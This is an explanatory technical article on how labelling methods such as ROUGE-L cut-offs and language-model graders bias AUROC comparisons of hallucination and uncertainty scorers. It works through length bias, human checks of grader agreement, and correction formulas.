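Exact matching with the reference works for a multiple-choice letter, but it marks "It opened in 1889" as wrong if the reference is "1889". Word-overlap labels are more lenient. ROUGE-L, a common version, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. Researchers combine the two into an F1 score and treat answers above a cut-off as correct.

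If the reference is a single word, an answer of $n$ words that contains it once scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

When the reference answer is just "1889", an F1 cut-off of 0.3 marks every correct answer longer than five words as wrong. "It opened in 1889" scores 0.4 and passes, but "The tower opened to the public in 1889" scores 0.22 and fails. Wrong answers can also pass. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a model that replies "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes", which scores 0.5.

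The cut-off matters too. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists published tests that used ROUGE cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. At the popular cut-off of 0.5, even "It opened in 1889" scores too low to count as correct.

Human graders handle differences in wording well, but they are slow and expensive. A language-model grader is meant to judge answers as a person would, at a much lower cost.

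### Grading claims with FActScore

A biography has no single reference answer, so researchers usually grade its claims one by one. *FActScore* (2023) introduced the standard procedure. A language model splits the text $y$ into a set of short claims, $\mathcal{A}_y$, and a grader checks whether a chosen source $\mathcal{C}$, such as a Wikipedia article, supports each claim. The score is the share of supported claims:

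$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}]$$

This measures precision and ignores what the text leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the procedure also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself.

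Tests of hallucination scorers rely on a label for each claim, but a claim labelled "unsupported" can still be true. A Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower might leave out who built its lifts, in which case a true claim about the builder would count as a hallucination. Few of the model's other samples would mention the builder either, so an entailment scorer would give the claim a low score and be marked right, while a non-contradiction scorer would give it a high score and be marked wrong. Entailment beat non-contradiction on claims in all ten of Bouchard and colleagues' settings, and gaps in Wikipedia could account for part of that lead.

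### How wrong labels change AUROC

Suppose first that the grader's errors are random, meaning unrelated to the scorer. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, $a$ the share of answers graded correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. AUROC compares pairs in which the grader marked one answer correct and the other wrong.

Both labels are right with probability $ab$, and the scorer then ranks the pair as the labels require with probability $A$. Both are wrong with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, and the chance falls to $1-A$. If only one label is wrong, the two answers are really of the same kind, so the ranking is a coin toss. Santilli and colleagues add up these cases, and their sum simplifies to

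$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUROC}} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)(A-0.5)$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Both scorers appear worse than they are, but the better one still ranks higher. The ranking holds whenever $a+b > 1$, apart from chance variation in small tests.

Grading errors that depend on an answer's length or wording can change how the scorers rank. The table shows six invented answers and two scorers, one that measures consistency and one that simply gives shorter answers higher scores.

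| Answer | Consistency scorer | Length scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct, short | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Correct, long | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Wrong, short | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, long | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, long | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the true labels, the consistency scorer ranks 8 of the 9 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89, and the length scorer ranks 7 correctly, for 0.78. If the labels instead come from word overlap, which marks the long correct answer wrong, two answers are labeled correct and four wrong, giving eight pairs. This single wrong label puts the worse scorer first, because the consistency scorer matches the labels on only 6 pairs and falls to 0.75, while the length scorer matches them on all 8 and rises to 1.00.

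### Length bias in published results

*The Illusion of Progress* shows the same reversal in real data. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer three sets of questions and labelled the answers twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini. The table gives AUROC for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Grader's labels |
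|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

When ROUGE-L was used to label the answers, counting their tokens beat every detector in the study. Mistral often wrote full sentences although the prompt asked for brief answers, and the ROUGE-L cut-off rejected most of them. The grader marked 39.0% of the model's answers correct and ROUGE-L only 7.8%, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four in five of the answers that the grader accepted.

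The paper's headline figure, a 45.9% drop for perplexity, somewhat overstates the change because the paper divides the difference by the lower AUROC. Measured from the starting value, the drop is 31%. ROUGE-L labels also don't always make a detector look better. For Llama on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored higher with the grader's labels (0.832) than with ROUGE-L's (0.769). Putting five sample answers in the prompt, which encouraged a uniform format, narrowed many of the gaps.

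Length also carries some real information about whether an answer is wrong, because wrong answers tended to be longer. Measured against the grader's labels, length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.73 across the models, question sets and prompts.

To decide which labels to trust, the researchers chose 200 of Mistral's answers on which the grader and ROUGE-L disagreed and had three people assess them. Agreement with the human consensus was 0.723 for the grader and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. These figures are a reason to prefer the grader when the two methods disagree, but they do not show how often it errs on ordinary answers.

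Santilli and colleagues ran a broader test, with seven labelling methods, eight scorers, four models and four question sets. Changing only the labels changed which scorers ranked highest. They attribute much of this to answer length, which affects both the scorers and the labels. One scorer multiplies an answer's token probabilities to get the probability of the whole answer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 4-token answer scores 0.81 and a 15-token answer 0.46. Word-overlap labels also penalise the longer answer, so the scorer appears to have detected an error.

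Simple length baselines did well when the labels came from word-overlap or embedding metrics, including BERTScore. They ranked last when the labels came from the two model-based graders, a prompted Qwen2.5-72B and AlignScore (a smaller model trained to check factual consistency). Those two graders agreed most closely with human labels on 450 answers, each assessed by four people.

Length is the easiest shared bias to find, but not the only one. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could make a model less certain and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. They also warn that a scorer may look better than it is if the same language model both scores and grades the answers, because the scores and grades could share errors.

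### A human check on short answers

In an August 2026 study comparing ensembles of scorers, Chauhan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade short answers. To check its grading, two annotators labelled 400 answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader had marked half of these answers correct and half wrong.

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
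|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 97.5% | 0.95 |
| Grader and first annotator | 98.8% | 0.97 |
| Grader and second annotator | 96.2% | 0.93 |

When the grader marks equal numbers of answers correct and wrong, the agreement rate is the average of $a$ and $b$, so the formula for random errors applies directly. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as between 0.78 and 0.79.

The labels were least certain on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The two annotators agreed on 92.5% of those answers, and the grader's labels matched one annotator's on 98.8% and the other's on 91.2%. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous reference answers.

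The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no sign of favouring its own answers. Its kappa with the first annotator was 0.97 on Gemini's answers and 0.98 on GPT-4o's, and with the second it was 0.92 and 0.93. This comparison with the annotators also helps address Santilli and colleagues' warning about using one model in two roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored and graded its own answers to the OpenR1 mathematics problems, and as a scorer it did much better than non-contradiction probability. But on the OpenR1 answers in the sample, its grades agreed with the two annotators' 100% and 98.8% of the time, so shared errors are unlikely to explain that result.

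The paper's authors did the annotation themselves by comparing each answer with the dataset's reference, so a faulty reference would mislead both them and the grader. They did not check any long answers or any answers from the other two models in the study. With only 80 answers per dataset, they could also have missed a small bias. The study's confidence intervals reflect how the researchers split the data, but they don't cover this uncertainty because the researchers calculated them as if every label were correct.

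### Claims and sentences from long answers

In Bouchard and colleagues' 2026 study of long answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash split, merged and graded the claims, and was also one of the models under test. To check whether its grades were biased toward its own text, the researchers had GPT-4o regrade 400 claims and 400 sentences from each of four models. Gemini had marked half of these items correct. The two models' grades matched on 89% to 92% of the claims and 82% to 85% of the sentences. Agreement was about the same on Gemini 2.5 Flash's text as on text from the other models.

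That is reasonable evidence against strong self-preference, but GPT-4o was also one of the models being tested, and the two graders may make the same mistakes. GPT-4o was usually stricter, marking fewer than half of the items correct in seven of the eight samples. In the study, people checked how responses were split into claims, but not the grades.

The lower agreement on sentences may help explain why scorers did worse on them. If GPT-4o's labels were all correct and Gemini's errors were random, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.74 for claims and 0.70 for sentences. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that sentences are harder to grade because one sentence can mix correct and incorrect claims.

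### Technical answers and incomplete references

Graders make more errors on specialised material, and the errors tend to go in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Despite overall agreement of 88.3%, 28% of the answers that the grader marked wrong were correct according to the humans, which is a serious problem for testing hallucination scorers. Even if these errors were random, they would reduce a true AUROC of 0.80 to a measured 0.71. They may well not be random, since the grader sometimes rejected answers that were accurate but not specific enough. Non-contradiction probability is lenient towards vague answers, so labels like these would probably put it at a disadvantage.

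Proofs are even harder for language models to grade. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a language model's ratings of students' solutions with those of human teaching assistants. Graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same rating 87% of the time, while the model matched the graduates 67% of the time and the undergraduates 63%. The model often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did, and it sometimes marked students down for using a different approach from the instructor's. Marking down unusual approaches in a hallucination benchmark could make consistency scorers look more accurate than they are, because they would also tend to give a low score to a valid proof that differed from the other sampled answers.

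Incomplete references cause similar errors on general questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers against references was too strict on 66 and too lenient on only 5. The researchers examined 26 answers that were labeled wrong based on the references but that human annotators judged correct. Language models given only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while models also given retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but if the reference doesn't settle the question, the grader needs another source.

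The same study shows that the effect of a grader's errors depends on which answers it gets wrong, as well as how many. On one model's TriviaQA answers, a grader's labels led to a different choice of confidence measure than human labels did. When the researchers moved the grader's errors at random among answers of the same kind, keeping the number of errors the same, the labels still led to the wrong choice in only 8.2% of the rearrangements.

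### Ways to make the labels more reliable

A human check is most useful if it samples separately from the answers graded correct and those graded wrong, since this gives estimates of $a$ and $b$. With 100 answers in each group and an accuracy of 95%, the margin of error is about four percentage points for each. If the errors look random, a researcher can reverse the formula to estimate the true AUROC:

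$$A = 0.5 + \frac{\widehat{\mathrm{AUROC}}-0.5}{a+b-1}$$

For the legal answers, this correction would change a measured 0.71 back to 0.80. It is invalid if the grading errors are related to the scorer, so it is worth checking first whether the misgraded answers are unusually long or have unusually high or low confidence scores.

Another safeguard is to use several graders, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) considers along with the computation it requires. Reporting AUROC separately for each grader shows how much the result depends on the labels, which an average would hide. Graders from different companies can still make the same error if they all rely on the same incomplete reference. An objective test, such as running a program, is better where one exists.

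Simple baselines can reveal benchmark problems that better grading would not fix. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a basic text-similarity method achieved nearly perfect scores on widely used hallucination benchmarks by exploiting flaws in their construction. It then tested 22 detectors on 12 open models while controlling for these flaws, and most of the established detectors performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were two classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. If answer length or a crude text comparison does as well as a sophisticated scorer, the benchmark may not be measuring hallucination detection.

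Small differences between scorers need the most caution. Combining scorers raises AUROC on short answers by an average of 0.03, and label errors that favour one method could easily create or hide a gap of that size.
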